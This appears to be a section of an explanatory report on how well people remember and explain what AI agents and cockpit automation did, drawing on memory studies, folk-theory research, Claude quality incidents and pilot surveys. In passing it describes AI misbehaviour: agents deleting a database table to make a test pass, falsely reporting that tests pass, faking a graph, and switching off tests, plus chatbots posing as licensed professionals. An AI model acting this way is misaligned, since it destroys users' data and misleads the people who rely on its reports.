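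An instruction to check a machine's work, such as a company's rule that staff must review everything an agent does, is also poor evidence that people check it. In a second study, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, on how often they followed wrong instructions from an aid and how often they missed events it didn't announce. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made a significant difference to either type of error. Telling students that they must verify everything did not reliably help. Students who were taught about the two types of error and how to prevent them followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

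### Who had the idea

The pilots and students had to remember what a machine had shown them. People who write with an AI system also have to remember which of them contributed what. Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 people from the United States and Britain, who returned about a week later for a memory test that few expected.

In the first session, each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. This made a two-by-two design, since each idea and each sentence could come from either the person or the chatbot. One participant, for example, took the idea "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and then wrote a sentence about tough buildings and roads. When participants worked alone, the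 software stopped them from opening the chatbot or pasting in text. When they entered ideas with the chatbot's help, the software only let them copy from it and delete text.

A week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen. For each sentence they said they remembered working on, they were asked whether they came up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then the same question about the sentence itself. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

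| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is the most striking figure because it is worse than chance. Participants had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Some false clue must have been leading them to the wrong answer, "on my own", which they gave for about 62% of these chatbot ideas.

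A general tendency to take credit can't explain all of this. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model that separates memory from guessing, and estimated that people who had forgotten an idea's source guessed "AI" 43% of the time. If participants had forgotten the source of every chatbot idea, they would have been right about 43% of the time, still better than the observed 37.7%.

Participants probably used the sentence itself as a clue to whose idea it was. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, so a person who recognised their own writing could easily infer that the idea was theirs too. This would also explain why they credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. Someone who always credited the idea to the sentence's writer would be right whenever the same source produced both, and wrong otherwise. The results lean towards this pattern.

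If so, the good scores for matching sources may reflect memory less than they appear to. Zindulka and colleagues recommend doing a whole task either alone or with AI because that supports more accurate memory, but it may only mean that people's usual inference happens to be right. They estimate from their model that people truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences.

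The paper reports the effect as an odds ratio of 0.05, which is easy to misread. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

- Idea and sentence both from the person: 0.924 / 0.076 ≈ 12.2
- Idea from the chatbot, sentence from the person: 0.377 / 0.623 ≈ 0.61
- Odds ratio: 0.61 / 12.2 ≈ 0.05

The odds of a correct answer fell by 95%, but the share of correct answers fell by much less, from 92.4% to 37.7%. The same calculation for a person's idea in the chatbot's words gives an odds ratio of about 0.15, close to the reported 0.14.

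### What a claim of credit is worth

The same percentages give likelihood ratios, which show how much a listener should learn from a claim about who had an idea.

| Statement about the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Made when true | Made when false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was mine" | Person | 92.4% | 62.3% | 1.5 |
| "It was mine" | Chatbot | 64.0% | 20.7% | 3.1 |
| "It came from the AI" | Person | 37.7% | 7.6% | 5.0 |
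| "It came from the AI" | Chatbot | 79.3% | 36.0% | 2.2 |

Suppose a person wrote up an idea, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the idea was the person's and a 50% chance that it was the AI's. If the person claims the idea, the chance that it was theirs rises to only about 60%. If the person credits the AI, the chance that it was the AI's rises to about 83%. People's claims to an idea were more reliable when the chatbot had written it up, since they then had less reason to mistake its idea for their own. These were honest errors by people with little to gain, and a developer whose promotion depends on the answer might be less reliable.

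People remembered who wrote a sentence better than who came up with an idea. When they had forgotten who wrote a sentence, they guessed "AI" 60% of the time, whereas with ideas they leaned towards crediting themselves. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a fluent finished sentence feels as though it came from outside, while an idea feels like one's own thought. Developers might similarly claim some of an agent's ideas as their own and credit the agent with code they wrote themselves, though nobody has shown this for code.

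Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. When they had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, they rated their confidence about the idea's source at around 80 out of 100, and were very slightly more confident when they were wrong. Confidence weakly tracked accuracy when the idea and the sentence came from the same source. At the end of the test, participants overestimated their scores by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably scored higher than the rest.

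Participants also said they remembered working on about 27% of the sentences that were new to them, rising to 39% when the sentence was about a problem they had worked on. The researchers had tried to make these sentences distinctive. The one about ocean plastic, for example, proposed a genetically modified kelp called AquaClean. Participants recognised 87% of the sentences they really had worked on, so they were about 3.3 times as likely to say they remembered a sentence if they had worked on it than if they hadn't, and only 2.2 times as likely for familiar topics. A developer who has spent a month on one database may similarly remember approving a command that only resembles ones they approved.

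The experiment differs from work with an agent in several ways. The tasks took minutes and the sentences were short. Participants could not look anything up, while a developer can often open the log. Participants also had to choose between two answers, but on a real project the true answer is often a mix of both, as when a developer suggests half of a fix and the agent finds the rest.

The person also made every final decision, whereas an agent makes many of its own. Zindulka and colleagues expect memory to be worse when the AI decides. That is plausible for memory of what was done, because people remember little of work they didn't do or watch. Memory of who did it could be better or worse. If the agent did the whole job while the developer was in a meeting, the developer has little work of their own to confuse with the agent's. The results suggest that the risk of confusion is greatest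 in ordinary back-and-forth, when the agent proposes something and the developer types it in, or the developer proposes it and the agent writes it.

### Recalling and reviewing what agents did

Two studies from 2026 deal more directly with agents, although neither repeats these memory tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* asked 73 people to recall a time when delegating work to an agent had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific failure, and their stories covered 14 of the 23 types of failure that the researchers had identified from Reddit posts. The researchers also showed participants scenarios of the different types and asked whether they had experienced them. How often people mentioned a type unprompted had almost no correlation with how often they recognised it (−0.06). For example, nobody had brought up over-positivity, but 81% of those asked about it said they had experienced it.

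An operator who is asked "Did anything go wrong?" may therefore leave out problems that a list of examples would bring to mind. But the extra problems reported in response to a list may not all have happened. *Babysitting AI Agents* had no record of what the agents had done to check answers against, and people who claim to remember a sentence about AquaClean kelp could also claim to remember a failure because the scenario sounds familiar. A prompted "yes" is more convincing if the operator can add details that weren't in the question.

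What operators can report also depends on what they see when the work is finished. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 regular users of agents completed runs that contained errors, either in the original request or in what the agent did. Participants understood the runs better and found more of the errors when they had a diagram of the agent's steps. Some errors were difficult or impossible to spot from the final output alone. The diagram wasn't enough by itself, though, and participants succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Because the study had only 20 participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

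## Studies of how users explain what AI systems do

A developer may correctly remember that an AI agent deleted a database table but be wrong about why. Researchers have collected many explanations such as "it got confused", first from users of social media and more recently from users of language models. They have checked much less often whether these explanations are true.

### Collecting folk theories

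In the 2010s, Motahhare Eslami, Michael DeVito and their colleagues studied what people believed about the software that chooses and orders posts on social media. Platforms rarely publish how their feeds work, so users build theories from what they see and what they hear from others. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Some users had theories about how to control their feeds, and others thought the software held back posts from people with certain identities. One theory was that a feed shows what the platform wants people to see, which can explain any feed after the fact but predicts almost nothing.

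Researchers usually elicit users' theories about an AI system by interviewing them, having them keep a diary, or asking them to draw how the system works. Interviewees may make up a theory on the spot because someone has asked for one. Diaries record explanations sooner after an event, but only for events the person noticed. Drawings show which parts people think a system has, but people may include some parts only because they were asked to draw something.

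According to Popowski and colleagues, this research focuses more on what users' theories reveal about their perceptions than on whether the theories are correct. That makes sense for a designer who wants to know why users are angry. It's less helpful to someone deciding whether to believe a developer, because a theory can be wrong even when many people sincerely believe it.

### A test with known answers

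Popowski and colleagues chose the ranking algorithms themselves, so they could check people's theories about them. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 25 rules for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants saw a feed with posts the rule ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom, but no description of the rule. They then predicted which of two new posts the rule would rank higher, first with feedback on their answers and then without. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

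The researchers expected people to predict a rule well only if it met three conditions at once.

| Condition | Meaning | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the rule comes readily to mind | Rank by commas as a share of all punctuation |
| Compact | The rule amounts to a single idea | Rank by writing quality or by its reverse, depending on how many likes the post has |
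| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way | Rank by likes, with random errors added |

("Aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety, where it usually concerns a system's goals or values.)

Participants were right 85% of the time about the five rules that met all three conditions and 54% of the time about the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the rest. The software's complexity mattered little. Participants did well when a neural network ranked posts by toxicity but badly when a simple program counted first-person pronouns.

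People can learn to predict a complicated system, but correct predictions don't show that they know how it works. One participant was right 87% of the time by putting the post with fewer words first, although the actual rule was a formula combining likes, retweets and views. Only 133 participants described their rule mostly or entirely correctly. About 100 others gave a wrong or weakly matching description and still got at least 80% of their predictions right, so at least four in ten of the good predictors had a poor explanation. Some of their mistakes were harmless, because retweets and views put these posts in exactly the same order as likes did.

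A listener learns more from failed predictions than from successful ones. Participants who had the rule completely right correctly predicted 97.5% of the answers, while those who had it completely wrong still predicted 55%. If a developer's theory of an agent keeps leading to wrong predictions, it is probably false, but a run of correct predictions is only modest evidence that it's true.

The wrong theories mostly used familiar ideas. Among participants whose rule ignored likes, views and similar counts, 44% still thought it used them. More than 50 participants described adding features to their theory after feedback contradicted it, and participants whose theories had several features rarely said how these combined. Such theories are hard to disprove. The explanation "It got confused" is also hard to disprove, because it fits almost any mistake.

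The experiment was easier than real life in some ways. The rules never changed, and the posts in each pair came from opposite ends of the ranking. Popowski and colleagues also caution that people may need to know about a system's internals to explain its errors, even if they can predict its ordinary behaviour without that knowledge. Their theory suggests that an agent's failures will be especially hard to explain. Developers can often predict what an agent will do when it acts as a sensible colleague would, because they can imagine doing the job themselves. When the agent deletes a table to fix a test, imagining how they would fix the test does little to help developers find the cause, because the agent has done something different.

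### How people explain chatbots

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative chatbot behaviour. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each with one neutral reply and one that used a tactic such as flattery. When a chatbot falsely presented itself as a licensed professional, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it made up academic references, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user.

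The same participants judged both scenarios, and they could not tell from either reply what had caused it. A company could have wanted a chatbot that sounds authoritative, or training could have produced the behaviour without anyone intending it. Participants probably relied on how deliberate each tactic looked. Their answers are good evidence of whom users blame, but the study could not test whether they blamed the right party.

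Participants also disagreed about what kind of thing the chatbot was. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, and others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group said it had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care or disappointment.

People who use language models regularly do this too. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 20 of whom switched between treating a model as a tool and as something like a person. One student described it as "just a mathematical framework" but also called it "he", thanked it, and felt bad about being rude to it. A developer who says "he got confused" may therefore not have a considered theory of the agent's mind.

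People who think of a machine as a person may also hold on to a theory about it despite contrary evidence. Viana and colleagues cite earlier research on forgiveness suggesting that people who see a system as a social actor capable of "missteps" excuse errors that should make them reconsider its reliability. A developer who says "it was having a bad day" can go on believing that the agent is dependable. But the interviews don't show students ignoring failures. Of the 36 students, 25 described losing trust and 22 had stopped using a model for particular tasks. Most had noticed the evidence against the tool and kept using it for other work.

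People's views of language models depend partly on what they have recently heard about them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

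| Type of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also included having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video had a similar effect on 604 new participants nine months later, but it did not noticeably change how much people relied on a model. In all four groups, participants' answers to factual questions matched the model's about three quarters of the time. The machine video did make people somewhat less likely to accept self-contradictory answers.

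A developer's choice of words may therefore reflect an advertisement more than what the agent did. In the ratings, people readily credited models with memory but seldom with feelings or intentions, so they may be more likely to mean "it forgot" literally than "it panicked" or "it lied". This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not study the words people use after something goes wrong.

Explanations that avoid human terms can also mislead. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that popular theories usually mistake a real feature of the technology for the whole. Lin did not survey users, so the list doesn't show how common each belief is.

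| Misconception | Lin's correction |
|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | They first learn by predicting the next piece of text, but finished products add further training and often tools |
| They give the average of the internet | They learn a range of possible continuations, and prompts and settings affect which one appears |
| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce text word for word, but they also recombine what they learned |
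| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the model itself, but the product may store information separately |
| Safety training is a removable filter | It changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks well without having a human-like mind |

A developer who says "it's just autocomplete, so it didn't know what deleting meant" explains why an agent deleted a table no better than one who says "it panicked", though the first explanation sounds more technical. The agent was also predicting text on the days when it deleted nothing, so text prediction alone doesn't explain why it deleted this table on this day.

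### "It panicked", "it lied" and "it forgot"

An explanation in mental terms often contains an accurate observation. Viana and colleagues interviewed a student whose graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The model had written a function that, in the student's words, "generated what it knew I wanted to like see". Anybody could run the function on different data and confirm that the graph didn't change. The student could be right about the code even if the model didn't "know" what the student wanted.

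A developer who says an agent "panicked" may be correctly reporting that it ran several drastic commands after an error message without checking their results. A log can confirm the commands and their order, but these can't establish that panic caused them. Haste is a sign of panic in people partly because they usually work more slowly, but an agent can run commands quickly when nothing is wrong. A team that believes the agent panicked might also choose a bad remedy, such as writing it calmer instructions when it would do better to take away the password to the live database. If the word came from the agent's own apology, the developer is only repeating a self-report.

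When users say "it lied", they usually mean that the agent output something false, such as "all tests pass". The log can show whether the tests ran. If they ran and failed, the model had the failure message in its input and still produced a sentence that contradicted it. If they never ran, the sentence had no basis. Both faults are serious, and they do the same harm to a colleague who relied on the sentence. But lying also requires an aim to mislead, and a single false sentence is weak evidence of one. The evidence would be stronger if, over repeated runs, false reports became rarer whenever the instructions mentioned that someone would check the results.

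"It forgot" can be close to literally true, depending on which kind of memory the speaker means. Lin distinguishes what a model learned in training, the text in its current input, and information the product stores elsewhere. Suppose the developer told the agent in the morning to leave the live database alone, and the agent reset it that afternoon. The software may have dropped the morning's message from the input to save space, or the developer may have given the instruction in an earlier session that the product did not carry over. "Forgot" describes both cases fairly well. It is misleading if the instruction was still in the input and the model failed to follow it, because repeating the instruction might not help.

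Long conversations can make a model less accurate even when no text is missing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns when the input included the earlier dialogue, although the tasks had not become harder. The replies remained coherent, so a user could easily miss the decline or notice it late. One experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and current models may lose less accuracy.

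### When users said Claude had got worse

In August and early September 2025, many users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, complained that its quality had dropped. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by one of them, lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Some users suspected that Anthropic was secretly giving them a cheaper version of the model.

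Users were right about the drop in quality. On 9 September, Anthropic acknowledged in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that bugs had been degrading some replies since 5 August. It published a technical postmortem on 17 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three bugs. One misrouted requests, affecting 16% of those sent to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of three models in late August. The third was in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for particular chips, and it affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

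According to the postmortem, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their later messages tended to go to the same server. One developer could therefore have had repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing unusual, and both accounts would have been accurate.

The users who suspected Anthropic of secretly reducing quality were probably wrong about the cause of the bad replies. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not inspect its servers. But it named specific bugs, dates and models, which people could compare with their own complaints. The users had only the bad replies to go on, and a bug can produce the same replies as a deliberate reduction in quality.

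In *Anthropic*, the programmer and blogger Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. For several weeks, users' complaints were better evidence about the service than Anthropic's test results.

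Much the same thing happened with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | Users found the agent less intelligent |
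| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | The agent seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | New instructions told the model to keep its messages short | Code quality fell |

Users who said "it forgot" were almost literally right, because the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier edits. Other users had complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, and Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible. They could report that symptom correctly without understanding the connection.

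The explanation "the model got worse" was less accurate, because the faults were in the software around the models. The models had not changed, and Anthropic found no problem in its API, the interface that lets other companies' programs use them directly. This did not change the quality of the code developers received, but it did change what they should have done about it. Raising the effort setting would have undone the first change, and starting a new session would have escaped the bug for a while.

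Users who thought that Anthropic had deliberately lowered Claude's performance were partly right in this case. The company chose the lower effort setting even though its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence. A notice in the product explained the change. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only if "models" excludes the settings that its product sends to them.

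Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Fortune found users who said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame.

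These two cases don't show that such complaints are usually right, since a company is unlikely to publish a postmortem when it finds nothing wrong. A model might also seem to get worse because its users expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines this possibility using votes in which people compare answers from two models. If the same two models get more "both are bad" votes over time, and neither harder questions nor changes to the models can account for it, the voters have probably become more demanding. Another possible reason is that people's requests change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that models trained on older requests did worse on newer ones as the gap between them grew.

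Rising standards and changing requests would usually make a model seem worse gradually, while a faulty update can do so suddenly. A sudden jump in complaints from many people is therefore better evidence of a fault than one person's sense of a slow decline. Dates can also help test a single complaint. None of the three changes was active on 12 April 2026, so they can't explain a sudden drop in quality that day for a developer who had installed the latest version of Claude Code.

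Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Those examples were just as useful when the users who provided them also believed the company was secretly saving money.

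## Surveys and voluntary reports of surprising machine behaviour

The people who complained about Claude chose to do so, and nobody knows how many others had the same trouble and didn't report it. A survey also reaches people who would never have complained, and one respondent's bad memory hardly affects the total. But if many operators share a misconception, surveying more of them won't correct it.

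### "What is it doing now?"

Researchers have little data on how often automation surprises happen on ordinary flights. Much of it comes from the answers of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts (2017) used these answers in *Automation surprise* to estimate how common and how serious surprises are. De Boer and Dekker then used part of the same data to compare the two models of automation surprise.

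The researchers recruited pilots through a mailing from the Dutch Airline Pilots Association, on pilots' websites, and at pre-flight briefings. One of their appeals was apparently a forum post by Fly-Over (2013), *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, which asked commercial pilots for ten minutes. Another user replied that pilots should be asking what they had told the automation to do, and wondered whether hindsight would bias pilots' recollections.

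The anonymous questionnaire had 20 questions. Its main part was about "the last time you exclaimed something like: 'What is it doing now?'" Asking about the last surprise was sensible, because a pilot's worst surprise would be untypical. But the last surprise a pilot remembered could be months old, and the pilot may have forgotten duller ones since. Just over half of the respondents were captains. The median pilot had 7,500 flight hours and flew 28 flights a month.

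De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights at 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude, and only one pilot reported damage. They expected that every one to three years a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report.

The estimate of three surprises a year could be too high, because pilots who had been surprised had more reason to fill in the questionnaire. De Boer and Dekker accept that voluntary participation may have biased the estimate. Less experienced pilots also reported more surprises, perhaps because experienced pilots understand the automation better, or because they no longer find the same behaviour remarkable.

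Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 (59%) said it had not changed their trust in the system. Seventeen (9%) chose one of the top three points on a six-point scale of lost trust, and the rest reported a smaller loss. The wording probably didn't inflate the 59%, since the question began by telling pilots that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy. Many had no good reason to lose trust. For example, one pilot knew why the aircraft can turn back towards the start of an approach when the crew programs a new one, but he was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

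### Broken, badly designed or misunderstood

Pilots could tick several causes for their last surprise, and in 63% of the events they ticked "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker don't take this literally. They point out that "malfunction" could mean three things:

1. The system did what its designers intended, but the crew expected something else.
2. The system followed its logic correctly, but the logic didn't do what its designers intended.
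3. The system was broken.

The researchers argue that aviation's strict certification makes bad design and broken equipment unlikely, so most of these pilots had probably misunderstood a working system. Nobody checked flight data or maintenance records to find out.

Other research gives their reading some support. Many of the pilots in the study by Mauro and colleagues could not explain what a properly working autoflight system had done, and such a pilot could easily conclude that it was broken. Trippe and Mauro studied 234 surprises that pilots had reported to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and identified what set off 213 of them. Pilots' own actions set off 66% and technical systems 24%. In 28 of the cases set off by pilots, the pilot was trying to cope with an equipment problem. In total, equipment trouble played some part in about 37% of the surprises, which is a fairer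 figure to compare with a survey that let pilots tick several causes. It is still well below the survey's 63%, although the analysts were also working from pilots' accounts.

The argument from reliability is weaker than it looks, because surprises are also rare, so systems that seldom fail can still cause a large share of them. For the pilots to be right, a malfunction would have to surprise each of them about twice a year, or on one flight in 180. Minor defects are much more common than that. Observers on 1,310 US airline flights recorded a malfunction, or a known defect with which the aircraft was allowed to fly, on 23% of them (Flight Safety Foundation, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data On Threats and Errors*, 2005). Most of these defects probably had nothing to do with the autopilot, but a surprise on only about one in 40 of the affected flights would be enough.

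De Boer and Dekker also believe pilots' answers selectively. They accept the answers when few pilots blame their own complacency, but not when many blame the machine. A pilot who can't tell a misunderstanding from a malfunction may not be able to recognise complacency either.

The answers about trust don't settle the matter. Since 63% of the pilots blamed a malfunction and 59% reported no loss of trust, at least 22% must have done both. These pilots may have used "malfunction" loosely, or thought that one faulty part was weak evidence about the system as a whole.

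The 63% figure is good evidence that pilots usually blame the machine at least in part. It probably overstates how often the machine was broken, but the true figure could still be substantial. Mechanics' findings would help estimate it, but Trippe and Mauro note that although pilots often told maintenance staff about a suspected fault, they rarely reported what the staff found.

"The agent malfunctioned" is ambiguous in the same way. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning was a malfunction in the third sense, but the lower default effort setting worked as Anthropic intended. A developer who had not read the notice about the new setting might have described both in the same words.

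### Twelve per cent or twenty-one

De Boer and Dekker's case for the sensemaking model also depends on how often pilots blamed different causes. They reason that pilots should often mention trusting the automation too much if complacency explains surprises, but should more often mention a lack of knowledge if the sensemaking model is right. They report that only 38 pilots (12%) mentioned too much trust or complacency.

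The 12% is 38 of the 315 reasons that pilots gave, but the 63% for malfunction is a share of the 180 events. The same 38 mentions equal 21% of events. The table shows all five causes as shares of both reasons and events. It treats the published percentages for manual input and knowledge as shares of events, as the paper's wording implies, and the counts marked "about" are calculated from those rounded percentages.

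| Cause | Mentions | Share of 315 reasons | Share of 180 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | about 113 | 36% | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | about 43 | 14% | 24% |
| Too much trust, or complacency | 38 | 12% | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | about 34 | 11% | 19% |
| Lack of situational awareness | 25 | 8% | 14% |

When both causes are counted on the same basis, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. The difference is only about four pilots and could easily be chance, but this result removes most of the contrast that de Boer and Dekker drew. When asked about surprises in general, pilots did rate lack of knowledge a little higher than too much trust (3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale). Apart from those ratings, this part of de Boer and Dekker's argument depends on taking "malfunction" to mean "I didn't understand the system",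 which is the point in dispute.

### What the crew never noticed

In the same survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, 7% said an alerting system had warned them, and 5% said a colleague had told them. None said they had learned of it from air traffic control. De Boer and Dekker take this as support for the sensemaking model, in which operators can realise without outside help that their understanding is wrong.

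The survey can't show that pilots notice most of the automation's unexpected behaviour, because the questionnaire covered only moments when they had noticed it. Suppose the automation did 1,000 unexpected things. The survey would show 89% self-discovery whether pilots noticed 900 of them, 801 without help, or only 100, 89 without help. De Boer and Dekker also mention that people may remember their successes better or may take credit for a discovery to protect their self-esteem, but consider this explanation slightly far-fetched.

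Controllers had a bigger role in the reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, noticing the problem before the pilots or at the same moment in 20% of all cases and in 69% of those where the aircraft strayed from its course. Controllers can see an aircraft's course on a screen, but not which autopilot mode is active.

Cockpit observers give a better idea of what crews miss. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on an ordinary flight and notes their errors and how they respond. Airlines promise not to penalise pilots for what the observer records, since crews would otherwise be on their best behaviour. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, report an average of about three errors per flight from more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines. Crews failed to detect or did not respond to about 45% of the errors in the audit archive, so the share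 they failed to detect must be lower.

These are crew errors, but they can make a machine behave in ways that surprise the crew. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a captain who meant to make the autopilot hold an altitude but accidentally pressed the button twice, which switched the function on and then off. Neither pilot noticed the second press. The captain noticed only that the aircraft was leaving its altitude, and he flew it back. If he had filled in the Dutch questionnaire, he could honestly have written that he discovered the surprise himself and that the system malfunctioned.

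One observer who tried to record everything found that crews caught even less. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes 60 flights on which Berman, an airline pilot, noted 899 departures from written procedure, many of them trivial. Crews corrected or discussed only 18% of these departures. They caught 14 of 18 mistakes on the panel where pilots enter targets for the autopilot, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. Skipping a verification usually has no visible effect, because the item is nearly always set correctly anyway.

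But crews noticed more than 18%. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, the most common reason pilots gave for letting a colleague's error pass was that they had seen it but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common was that they hadn't noticed it. Berman also probably missed some departures from procedure while he was writing notes.

A developer working with an agent will notice a wrong edit more easily than a skipped check. Changing the wrong file may break the program, but skipping a test that would have passed has no visible effect, so the developer has nothing to mention in a survey.

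### One false memory among 75

Voluntary reports similarly leave out some failures of memory. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those that ASRS received about airline operations in 2001. They found 75 in which a pilot's memory had failed. In 74 of these, the pilot had forgotten to do something, such as resetting an altimeter. Only one involved a false memory, in which a crew remembered another crew's clearance as their own. Dismukes, in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, calls this result "startling".

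Nowinski and colleagues suggest that such failures may really be rare. Experienced pilots have practised their tasks so often that they are unlikely to forget how to lower the landing gear, and they can look up a radio frequency on a chart. This is a good explanation of why pilots seldom forget facts and skills, but it doesn't explain why they would seldom misremember events, such as whether they checked a switch on this flight or on yesterday's. Practice could make such errors more likely, because each flight adds another memory of having checked the switch.

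Pilots also can't report a memory error until they discover it. Thirteen of the reports described landing without clearance, nearly always because the crew had forgotten to switch the radio to the control tower. Most of these crews found out soon after landing, when they went to call ground control and saw that the radio was still on the previous frequency. People with false memories don't usually get a reminder like this. The pilots in Mosier's simulator who remembered nonexistent signs of a fire could not have reported a memory failure, because they believed the signs had been there.

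Some of the 74 cases of forgetting may also involve false memories. Nowinski and colleagues point out that a crew nearing the runway may confuse the present flight with the many earlier ones on which they had already received clearance by that point. If so, the crew both forgot to call the tower and falsely remembered being cleared, but the study counts the report only as forgetting. Many other reports contained too little information to tell whether memory had failed.

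The one case in 75 is weak evidence of how often pilots misremember events. Given what happened in the simulator, it seems likely that a good part of the result is due to people not noticing their own memory errors. A developer who looks for a backup and finds none may report "I forgot to take a backup", but is much less likely to report "I wrongly remember checking the database name", because someone who knew the memory was wrong would no longer trust it.

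### Which events reach a database

People also choose which of the events they noticed are worth reporting. In 64% of the ASRS surprises that Trippe and Mauro studied, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In the Dutch survey, fewer than 10% of surprises led to an undesired aircraft state. The two measures are not identical, but we would expect a wide gap like this if pilots mostly file reports when an aircraft strays from where it should be.

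If developers report serious incidents more often than minor ones, a database of AI incidents could greatly overstate the proportion that are serious. Suppose agents make small unrequested changes in 1,000 sessions and delete important data in ten. If developers report 1% of the small changes and half of the deletions, the database will receive ten reports of small changes and five of deletions. Deletions would make up a third of the reports but only 1% of the incidents. The database would still be useful for learning that deletions happen and how.

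Publicity also affects which incidents get recorded. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an American advocacy group, argues that existing AI incident systems mostly store incidents that received media attention. They are much more likely to include a case where an agent deleted a well-known company's database than one where an agent quietly switched off a test at a small firm.

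*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a newer system that lets anyone report a flaw or incident involving any general-purpose AI system. It is meant to send each report to everyone who needs to see it, because people now often tell only one company about a flaw that affects several. When it launched as a demonstration in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

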